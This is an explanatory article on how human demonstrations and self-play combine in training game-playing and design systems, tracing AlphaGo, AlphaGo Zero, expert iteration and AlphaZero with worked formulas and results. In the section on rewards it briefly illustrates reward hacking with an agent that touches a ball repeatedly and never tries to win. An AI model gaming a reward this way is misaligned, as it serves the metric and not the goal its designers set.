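# Human examples and self-play: hybrid training pipelines compared with AlphaZero-style learning, in games and in design

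## What do people supply to a learning system?

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill by adjusting numbers in response to data, instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Such programs have beaten the strongest human players at the board game Go, and engineers have tried related methods on chip layouts, structures and software. Many of these systems first learn to reproduce a large collection of human games or finished designs, then improve by practice. AlphaGo, the Go program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2016, began this way. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from games against itself, without first copying human games.

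How much do human examples help, and could a machine learn to design something complicated without any? To answer, we need terms for the learning methods and then a list of everything people supply, because examples are only one part of it.

### Policies and values

Researchers describe games and design tasks in the same terms. An *agent*, the learning program, observes a *state*, takes an *action*, and sometimes receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it is doing. In board games, the position is the state, a move is an action, and the win, draw or loss at the end is the reward (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). In a design task, the state might be a half-finished floor plan, the action adding a wall, and the reward a score from a program that checks the building.

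A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in a state s. In some chess position a policy might put 0.6 on one move, 0.3 on another and 0.1 on a third. A *value function* predicts how well things will turn out from a state if the agent goes on following its policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards still to come, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 15 steps from now counts for about 0.86. Chess and Go need no such reduction (γ = 1), and the only reward comes at the end of the game, so the value is the expected result. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a value of 0.5 could mean three wins for every loss.

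For a tiny game, a programmer can store the policy and value in a table with one row per state. Chess has too many states for a table, so the usual substitute is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a state as input and returns an approximate policy or value, even for states that never came up in training.

### Learning from answers, learning from results

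In *supervised learning* the trainer has inputs paired with answers and adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the answers. A *loss* measures the remaining error. *Imitation learning* is the case where the answers are an expert's actions, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, minimises the negative log-likelihood, as *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) sets out:

loss = −log π(expert's action | state), averaged over the recorded examples

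If the policy gives the expert's move a probability of 0.25, the loss on that example is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to zero at a probability of 1. It does not depend on whether the expert's move was good. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the reward in imitation learning is often missing or unused, and the aim is to replicate the expert.

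*Pre-training* is the first stage of training, usually on a large body of existing data, before anyone adapts the system to a particular task. For language models, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model predicts each word or word fragment from those before it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. When people wrote the text, pre-training amounts to imitating them on a very large scale.

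In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an agent tries actions, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards whatever raised the total, without being shown the correct actions. Unlike imitation, this requires somebody or something to stumble on the good actions first. Plaat gives the example of a newcomer to a neighbourhood who has found one route to the supermarket. Always taking that route is safe, but there may be a shorter one, which the newcomer can find only by trying a detour. The problem gets much worse when reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, a beginner who chooses at random will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

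*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which the opponents are current or earlier copies of the learner. *Pure self-play* starts from random weights and uses no human demonstrations. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes self-play as a way to substitute computing power for data. It adds that self-play suits problems where competition between two agents generates the data the task requires, a restriction that matters a good deal for engineering.

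### Measuring drift and measuring strength

Systems that imitate first and practise later need some measure of how far practice has moved them from the imitation. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over every option x

In a position with two moves, the imitated policy Q might give each move a probability of 0.5, while the policy P, after practice, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of P from Q is then 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two policies agreed. It is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q gives 0.51.

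Trainers turn this into a *KL penalty* by having the agent maximise the reward minus β times its divergence from a fixed reference policy, where β sets the price of drifting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-reward responses. For a single choice the best policy under the penalty has a neat form:

best π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp( reward(a) / β )

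If two actions have equal probability under the reference and one earns 1 more in reward, that action becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. An action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward. So when the reference imitates people, human habits keep influencing the system throughout reinforcement learning, even without new human examples.

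For playing strength the standard scale is *Elo*. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. Ratings only compare players within the pool that produced the games. If a program plays only copies of itself, its rating can rise by hundreds of points without measuring how well it would play against a person.

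### Five channels of human input

People shape a learning system in at least five ways, and each has a counterpart in driving lessons:

- Demonstrations. The learner watches the instructor park.
- Rules, simulator and representation. There is a highway code, an empty car park to practise in, and a dial that shows speed as a number.
- Reward or objective. The examiner has a marking sheet.
- Choice of tasks and curriculum. Side streets come first and the motorway later.
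- Architecture and tuning. Someone picks a car with an automatic gearbox and books two lessons a week.

A demonstration can be a recorded game, a finished drawing or a worked solution. People usually mean demonstrations when they say that a system learned "from human data".

People supply the rules of the game, which are easy to overlook because those of a board game fit on a page or two. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used them to work out the position after each imagined move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Its developers also decided how to represent the board and the moves as grids of numbers. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (2022) traces how DeepMind removed human games and domain knowledge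 between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and then removed the rules with MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of how a game unfolds. MuZero still needed code written by people to run the games and report the results. In engineering, a simulator of airflow or of a circuit does this job, and it takes far more human work to write than the rules of Go.

People also supply the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, notes that this kind of learning relies on the user to define the reward, and gives an example of how that goes wrong. A designer wants a football-playing agent to learn faster, so they add a small reward for touching the ball. The agent may then learn to touch it over and over and never try to win. This kind of failure is called *reward hacking*. A designer can add hints safely by scoring each state with some function Φ and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current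 state) to the reward. Over a whole episode the hints then cancel, up to a constant, and the best policy stays the same. This method preserves the original objective but doesn't correct it if it was wrong.

When nobody can write down the objective, people can supply it by judging outputs. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the common recipe for language models. The model first imitates human demonstrations. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and the trainers fit a *reward model* to their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher on the reward model, under a KL penalty. The reward model converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one, using the same S-shaped curve as Elo ratings. A difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points,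 or a 73% chance of preference.

People also choose the problems a system trains on. For a language model, that means choosing the practice questions. For a game agent, it can mean generating a new level for every attempt so that memorising one level won't help. Self-play takes over part of this work because the opponent improves along with the learner, but people still choose the game.

Architecture and tuning are the least visible channel of human input. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2018) disputed DeepMind's description of its Go and chess programs as starting from a blank slate. He pointed out that programmers had built in the tree search and chosen network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. He contrasted these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had only the screen,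 the score and the joystick to work with, and no search or rules. Neither the Atari system nor AlphaZero had human demonstrations, but people gave AlphaZero much more through the other channels. People also do the tuning, and the amount varies a lot between systems. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team behind the language model Tülu 3 ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations before settling on a training recipe. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, could reuse nearly all of one set of settings across three games.

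### Two families of training

A *hybrid pipeline* combines supervised learning on examples with reinforcement learning, which happens either afterwards or at the same time. The table compares it with pure self-play and lists human examples in the hybrid column.

| Channel | Hybrid pipeline | Pure self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Human games, designs or text, mostly at the start | None |
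| Rules, simulator, representation | People write them | People write them |
| Reward or objective | A game result, a simulator's score or a model of human preferences | Usually the result under the rules of the game |
| Tasks and curriculum | People choose the tasks and often their order | People choose the game; copies of the learner provide the opposition |
| Architecture and tuning | People choose them, often with a KL penalty towards the imitated policy | People choose them, often including a search procedure |

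The two families differ most sharply in the first row, demonstrations. Comparing them is therefore a fair test of demonstrations only if the other four rows stay the same, but developers often change several of those at once.

### A supervised loss does not need a human label

In supervised training, the loss measures how far the model's output is from a target. A person doesn't have to supply that target. Similarly, a pupil who works through a long sum and then memorises the result is learning from an answer that no teacher supplied.

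AlphaZero's training resembles supervised learning, but no person supplies the answers. For each position in its games, a lookahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores promising continuations many times and returns a probability for each move. Training then adjusts the network to bring its own move probabilities closer to those of the search, using the same kind of logarithmic loss that behaviour cloning applies to an expert's moves. It also brings the network's value prediction closer to the final result of the game. Marcus wrote in a footnote that the programs generate their own training databases and learn from them "in a partly supervised fashion". AlphaZero therefore uses supervised learning even though it uses no human data, if "data" means examples of play.

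A system can also learn from a great deal of human input without using a supervised loss. For example, a person could score each of a robot's attempts out of ten, and the robot could learn from those scores by reinforcement.

Machine-made labels can also derive from human examples. In *distillation*, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model learned from human writing, the new model learns from that writing indirectly. A claim that a system used no human data is therefore true only if none was used at any stage of training, including the training of earlier models, back to the first set of random weights.

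### Three readings of "without supervised components"

The question of whether an agent could learn complex design "without supervised components" can therefore mean three different things:

1. No human demonstrations: nothing in the training history imitates what people did.
2. No supervised loss: no stage fits the network to given answers, whatever produced them.
3. No human specification of the goal: people don't say what counts as success.

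AlphaZero meets the first and fails the other two, because the rules of chess define winning. A language model that learned from human text fails the first, even if the last stage of its training used only rewards. It's hard to think of a system that strictly meets the third. Some researchers reward an agent for exploring, with no outside goal, but a person wrote that formula too. The amount people have to specify varies, from a line or two for checkmate to many pages of requirements for a hospital.

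None of the three readings covers Marcus's complaint, which is about built-in structure. A fourth reading, "no human design of the learner", would be of little use because no system could meet it. Marcus cites a theorem that every learning method must favour some ways of generalising over others, and somebody has to choose the method a machine uses.

The second reading is mostly about technique, and knowing that a search procedure produced the training targets does little to help a designer who has no examples to offer. The first reading concerns the main practical difficulty, since human examples can be scarce, expensive or mediocre. The following sections mainly test the first reading and return to the other two where a system's training method or goal makes them relevant.

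## How did the first AlphaGo combine human games with reinforcement learning?

AlphaGo learned in stages. One neural network learned to copy human moves, a second started from that copy and improved by self-play, and a third learned to predict who would win. During a game, a search procedure used what they had learned to choose moves. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to defeat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports separate tests of many of the parts, which show fairly well what the human games contributed.

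A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. A good policy narrows the search to plausible moves, and a good value function lets the program evaluate positions without playing them out. AlphaGo learned the policy for its search from human games and the value function mostly from self-play.

### Copying strong players

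Imitating human moves alone had produced decent Go programs before AlphaGo. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained networks that predicted up to 44.4% of expert moves and consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known older program. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network that predicted 55% of expert moves and won 97% of its games against GNU Go without looking ahead. Maddison, Huang and their two co-authors all later worked on AlphaGo.

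The AlphaGo team took 160,000 games from the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper end of the server's scale. The games contained 29.4 million positions, and the team set aside a million of them for testing. The network received each position as a stack of 48 grids of numbers and returned a probability for each legal move. Training used the behaviour-cloning loss and took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

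The most accurate network predicted the human move in 57.0% of the test positions, but AlphaGo did not use it in matches. It averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match network scored 55.4% and took 5 milliseconds. The more accurate network won 69% of the games between them when both chose moves directly, but only 5% when both were used inside AlphaGo's search, presumably because its slowness meant the search could examine far fewer positions.

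AlphaGo also needed a policy fast enough to finish an imagined game in about a millisecond. The result of such a game, called a *rollout*, gives a rough idea of who is ahead. The rollout policy learned from 8 million positions from human games on Tygem, another Go server. It scored moves using small patterns of nearby stones and a few handcrafted features, without a deep network. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

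### Practising against earlier versions

The reinforcement learning stage began with a copy of the supervised network. This copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The variety kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The method, a *policy gradient*, is closely related to imitation. For each move, the two kinds of training change the weights as follows:

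imitation: change ∝ gradient of log π(human's move | position)

self-play: change ∝ z · gradient of log π(own move | position)

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm fastest, and z is the final reward for the player who made the move. The update makes the network's own moves more probable after a win, as the earlier training did with human moves, and less probable after a loss.

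Every move in a game gets the same z, so training makes a blunder more likely if the network went on to win the game. Over many games these errors tend to cancel, because good moves turn up more often in wins. The lecture notes *AlphaGo* attribute the success of this crude method to the strong start that imitation provided. In a second pass through the pipeline, the team reduced the noise by replacing z with z − v, where v was the value network's prediction for the position. A win from a position with a predicted value of 0.8 then counts for only 0.2, while a win from −0.8 counts for 1.8.

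The reinforcement learning stage used 1.28 million games, in 10,000 batches of 128, and took one day on 50 GPUs. The update had no KL penalty or other term to keep the network close to its starting policy, so the human games influenced the result only through the starting weights.

### How much did the practice help?

The policy trained by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. The two networks had the same structure and were built on the same human data, so this is a fairly clean measure of what self-play added. But the supervised policy had also been the self-play policy's first training opponent. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economic reading of AlphaGo, points out that a policy can beat the one it started from without being better against other opponents.

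Without search, the policy trained by self-play also won 85% of its games against an outside opponent, Pachi. Pachi was the strongest open-source Go program of the time and ran 100,000 simulated games before each move. Silver and colleagues compare the 85% with the 11% won against Pachi by an earlier network from Maddison and colleagues, which was trained by supervised learning alone.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the rise from 11% to 85%. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's supervised network, also playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi, with Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. Much of the improvement over the 2014 network therefore came before any self-play. The conditions of the three tests differed, so it is unclear exactly how much each stage contributed.

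### Why human games made a poor value network

The team trained the value network last. When they trained it on positions from the KGS games, each labelled by who had won, the network memorised the results of particular games and predicted poorly on new ones. Its mean squared error, the average of (z − v)², was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions.

The training data contained too few separate results. Its 28 million positions came from only about 160,000 games, or about 180 positions per game, and all the positions from a game had the same winner. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone, so a network could memorise a game's result and reproduce it for every position in that game.

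Self-play could supply as many results as the team had computing time for. They generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game, by the following recipe:

1. Pick a random move number between 1 and 450.
2. Play up to that point with the supervised policy.
3. Play one legal move completely at random.
4. Let the practised policy finish the game for both sides.
5. Keep only the position after the random move, labelled with the final result.

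The network's errors were then 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The old and new test positions came from different kinds of games, so the best sign that the memorising had stopped is the gap between training and test error, which shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. A single evaluation by the network was almost as accurate as the average of 100 rollouts with the policy trained by self-play, and used about one 15,000th of the computation.

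Human play still influenced this data because the supervised policy played the first part of every game, but the labels came from machine play.

A later experiment suggests that human games can teach a value function. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a newer network on KGS games and got errors of 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing. That network predicted moves and results together, and the trainers gave the error on results only a hundredth of its usual weight. Having to predict moves as well apparently kept it from memorising results. The 2016 failure was thus partly due to the training method, and using self-play data was one of at least two ways to fix it.

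### Putting the networks into a search

AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. It followed one line of play after another from the current position, and at each step it took the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through the move so far, N is the number of those lines, and P is the move's *prior*, the probability that the supervised policy gave it. At first the search chooses moves largely by P, which comes from human games. As N grows, the bonus u shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q, so the search can favor a move with good results even if its prior was low.

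When its search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two evaluations of it, one from the value network and one from a single rollout to the end of the game. When its search time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part was worth by removing it and playing a tournament at five seconds per move:

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo rating |
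|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| No value network, rollouts only | 2,416 |
| No rollouts, value network only | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Supervised policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, the largest loss from taking out a single part. That version still had some guidance from a simpler policy that judged moves by patterns of stones. The table therefore compares a good prior with a crude one and doesn't show how AlphaGo would have done with no prior. The complete program won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs.

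### Why did the weaker policy guide the search better?

AlphaGo played worse when the team used the practised policy for the priors, even though that policy beat the supervised one more than four times out of five. The practised policy therefore affected play during a match only through the value network, which had learned from that policy's games.

Silver and colleagues' explanation, which they qualified with "presumably", was that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They gave no figures for the comparison and did not test the explanation, but the search formula shows how it could work.

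Suppose the best move in a position looks only second best at first glance. A human-like policy might give the favourite a prior of 0.4 and the better move 0.2. If their Q values are equal, the search tries the better move after one or two visits to the favourite. A policy that has learned to commit to one move might give them priors of 0.95 and 0.01, and the search would then visit the favourite about 95 times before trying the better move. Such confidence does little harm to a player who must move at once, if the favourite is usually right, but a search needs a shortlist of plausible moves because it can check them.

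Policy-gradient training does not encourage a network to keep several candidate moves, because it rewards winning, and a policy that always plays its strongest move wins more often than one that sometimes plays its third choice. Training on human games preserves variety because strong players choose different moves in similar positions, and the imitation loss penalises a network that gives any of those moves a very low probability.

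For the value function, however, AlphaGo was stronger with a network based on games played by the policy trained by reinforcement learning than with one based on the supervised policy's games. Ideally, a value function would give the result under perfect play by both sides, and the results of games between stronger players come closer to that. If winning from a position requires a difficult sequence of moves, weaker players will often miss it and lose, so the position will be labelled incorrectly. Variety matters less here because the value network returns a single number.

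So imitation and self-play served different purposes in the finished program, and each worked better than the other for its own purpose. But this finding concerns one kind of reinforcement learning, a policy gradient method that didn't use search during training, so it doesn't show that a policy trained without human games must guide the search poorly. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of the next section, trained its policy to match the results of the search.

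### What was human in AlphaGo Fan, Lee and Master?

AlphaGo is the name of several programs, and the one described so far is AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. Its networks were larger than AlphaGo Fan's, and its value network learned from quick games that AlphaGo played with its full search. The team repeated this process several times, using each improved program to produce the next set of games. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, it used the same learning algorithm, search and network structure as AlphaGo Zero, but started from supervised training on human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts.

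| Channel | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | KGS games for the policy, Tygem games for the rollouts | Much as in Fan | Human games for the starting weights; rollouts as in Lee |
| Rules, simulator, representation | Rules of Go; 48 input grids, some handcrafted | Much as in Fan | Rules of Go; handcrafted features as in Lee |
| Reward or objective | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win or loss |
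| Tasks and curriculum | Pool of earlier opponents; recipe for value positions | Several rounds of quick games with search | Self-play with search |
| Architecture and tuning | Separate policy and value networks; search with rollouts | Larger separate networks; search with rollouts | One network for moves and values; search with rollouts |

Most of the 48 grids in the second row recorded facts that follow directly from the rules, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones or how many stones a move would capture. Others reflected a player's experience. Two marked whether a move would work in a *ladder*, a chase across the board that beginners learn early, and one marked legal moves that did not fill in the player's own safe spaces.

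These extra grids improved move prediction only slightly, but they made AlphaGo a stronger player. A network of the same size with only 12 grids (the stones, the recent moves and a constant grid) predicted 54.7% of human moves, compared with 55.4% with all 48. When the team used the 12-grid network in AlphaGo's search, that version won 34% of its games against the full version.

AlphaGo's performance also depended on tuning its search settings, and a program did much of that tuning. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, the team first tested settings one at a time, with 1,000 games for each value. Testing six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days on 400 GPUs. The team then switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to pick the next settings to try. In two rounds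 of tuning before the Lee Sedol match, better search settings raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%, or about 100 Elo points each time. The best values were very different from those people had found by hand.

The quick players that generated training games gained even more from the tuning, between 129 and 300 points in four key versions. The policy had gained a comparable amount, about 240 points, from self-play. As AlphaGo developed, the tuning also shifted weight from the rollouts to the value network. This eventually led the team to drop rollouts, along with the last policy that judged moves by handcrafted patterns.

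Of the three programs, Master is closest to AlphaGo Zero with human examples added. But Master also had the handcrafted inputs and the rollouts, so a difference in strength between the two can't be attributed to the examples alone.

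## How does AlphaZero learn without human games?

AlphaZero gets its training examples from its own search instead of from people. Training makes the network more likely to choose the moves that the search ranked highest. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which produces better examples. DeepMind first used this loop in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program it announced in October 2017. AlphaZero followed in December, using a simpler version of the loop to learn chess and shogi as well as Go.

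### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. Given a position s, it returns a probability p for each move and a value v, which predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe training as a cycle:

1. Start with random weights, so that the probabilities and values mean nothing.
2. Run 1,600 simulations from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the average, Q, of every move on the way there.
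3. Turn the number of visits to each move into a probability, π, and choose a move. For the first 30 moves of the game, the program picks at random in proportion to the visits, which makes the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
4. Play to the end and score the game by the rules. The result z is +1 for every position where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
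5. Adjust the weights, using positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, so that p moves closer to π and v closer to z.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new network.

The bonus U has the same purpose as in the first AlphaGo. In full, it is

U = k · P · √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

where P is the network's probability for the move and k sets how much the search explores. At the start of each search, the program replaces a quarter of the weight in the network's probabilities with random noise. A move that the network has wrongly dismissed then still has a chance of a visit. In the first AlphaGo, human games had kept a variety of moves in play, and AlphaGo Zero needed another source of variety.

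Step 5 minimises this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second has the same form as the behaviour-cloning loss, except that the target spreads probability over several moves instead of putting it all on one. In the third, θ is the set of all the network's weights and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. With c = 0.0001, this term is a weak penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising.

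AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard against getting worse. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it had to win more than 55% of them to take over generating training games.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and predicts a value of 0.1. A search of 100 simulations visits A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The player to move later wins, so z = 1. Then:

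policy loss = −(0.2 · log 0.6 + 0.7 · log 0.3 + 0.1 · log 0.1) ≈ 1.18

value loss = (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81

Move B gains probability and A loses it. Networks of this kind compute a score for each move and convert the scores to probabilities. The loss changes each score in proportion to π − p, which is −0.4 for A, +0.4 for B and zero for C. If training changed the scores by half those amounts, the probabilities would become about 0.51, 0.38 and 0.10. The value would also rise from 0.1 towards 1. In practice, each step averages over 2,048 positions, so a single position has much less influence.

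B's probability rises because B's share of the search's visits was larger than the probability the network gave it. It would have risen just as much if the player had lost, and only the value would have moved the other way. By contrast, the policy gradient in the first AlphaGo made every move of a lost game less likely, including the good ones.

We can also use the visit counts to estimate roughly how much better B looked during the search. With k = 1, the bonus U at the end is 0.29 for A and 0.04 for B. For the search to keep choosing B, B's average result Q must have been about 0.24 higher than A's.

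### Why does search improve the policy?

The network's move probabilities are initial estimates, which the search checks by playing moves forward. The search uses the exact position that follows each move, averages many evaluations instead of relying on one, and near the end of a game can reach final positions, where the rules give the true result. Reaching final positions matters most at the start of training, when the network's values are noise. Once the network evaluates late positions accurately, searches from slightly earlier positions can use those evaluations, so accurate evaluation can spread back towards the opening.

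In reinforcement learning, *policy improvement* means turning a policy into a better one. Silver and colleagues found that tree search made AlphaGo Zero's policy much stronger on average, although misleading values can lead the search to worse moves in some positions. After 40 days of training, the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, so the network still had much to learn from search.

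Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method and named it *expert iteration*. The network (the "apprentice") is trained to imitate the search (the "expert"), and then guides a stronger search. The first version of their paper appeared before the AlphaGo Zero paper, which DeepMind had already submitted.

They worked on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their 9×9 board was small enough to test the two halves of the loop separately. For the imitation half, they trained a network on the moves of a plain tree search that used no neural network. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. For the improvement half, they used the network to guide the same search, and the guided version won 97% of games against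 the plain one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with the policy gradient method from the first AlphaGo. Both started from the same network, and neither used a value network. Over five runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, with little variation between runs. This suggests that search contributes a lot beyond self-play alone. Consistent with this, two older Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, learned from self-play without a loop like expert iteration's and reached only a weak amateur level, though they also had far less computing power.

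Another Hex experiment helps explain why AlphaGo Zero did not need human games as a source of varied suggestions. One network learned only the move that the search chose, while another learned the full distribution of the search's visits across moves. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. The distribution preserves good second and third choices and gives little weight to bad ones.

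### How strong did AlphaGo Zero become?

DeepMind trained two versions, both with networks made up mainly of *residual blocks*. A residual block is a group of layers with a shortcut that lets information bypass them, and these shortcuts make very deep networks easier to train.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
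| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match opponent | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result for AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The first version of AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training; AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. Their match used the same time limits as AlphaGo Lee's games against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many machines.

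In a separate tournament, the 40-day version was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan. Its 327-point lead over Master predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, close to the 89 that AlphaGo Zero won in their match.

After three hours of training, the network went greedily for captures, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory. It found many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that they had not known. It learned ladders, a type of chase, only late in training. The first AlphaGo had special input grids for ladders, so in this case human knowledge had spared it a good deal of learning.

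### Which comparison isolates the human games?

The 100–0 match is the most striking result but the least informative about human examples, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games and combined each with the same search. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead has an expected score of 99.9%, so the new design alone could account for most of the 100–0 result. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited mainly the new training algorithm, but the match doesn't show how much each change contributed.

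In a cleaner test, the team trained two networks of AlphaGo Zero's design, one through self-play and the other to predict human moves from the KGS games. The human-trained network predicted human moves with 60.4% accuracy. With search, it was stronger at first, but the self-play network beat it within 24 hours of training. The self-play network remained worse at predicting human moves, so it didn't become strong by rediscovering human play exactly.

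The two networks in this test had the same design but learned from different amounts and kinds of data. The human collection had about 160,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero, at a steady rate, would have played about 1.6 million in its first 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's move targets also covered several moves per position, while a human game shows only the move the player chose. The most important difference is that the human-trained network did not go on to train by self-play. The experiment therefore compares imitation alone with self-play alone. Imitation alone gave the weaker result, but the experiment did not test whether imitation would have been a good starting point for self-play.

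The comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closer to answering that, because Master trained through self-play after its human start, but it also had the handcrafted inputs and rollouts. The extra inputs had helped the 2016 program, so they seem unlikely to explain Master's defeat. Measuring the value of the human start would require two runs with the same inputs, search and amount of computation, differing only in whether the weights start random or trained on human games.

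Silver and Hassabis also argued that AlphaGo Zero was stronger because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. Master doesn't fit that argument well, because it began with human games and still beat top professionals 60–0, so imitating people evidently did not cap its strength at human level. Imitation might still have given Master human habits that were hard to unlearn, but its match with AlphaGo Zero can't show whether it did. The results do establish that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go, and that any lasting advantage from them was too small to keep Master from losing to AlphaGo Zero.

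### One program for three games

AlphaZero dropped several features of AlphaGo Zero. It had no 400-game test for new networks and simply kept updating a single one. It also ignored the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, which AlphaGo Zero had used to get eight training positions out of every one. Finally, it predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. The AlphaZero paper reports three training runs, each from random weights, and a 100-game match after each:

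| Game | Training | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million games, 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 24 million games, 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 21 million games, 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60–0–40 |

The training times are short because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. A single TPU would have taken about five years for the chess run and 19 years for the Go run.

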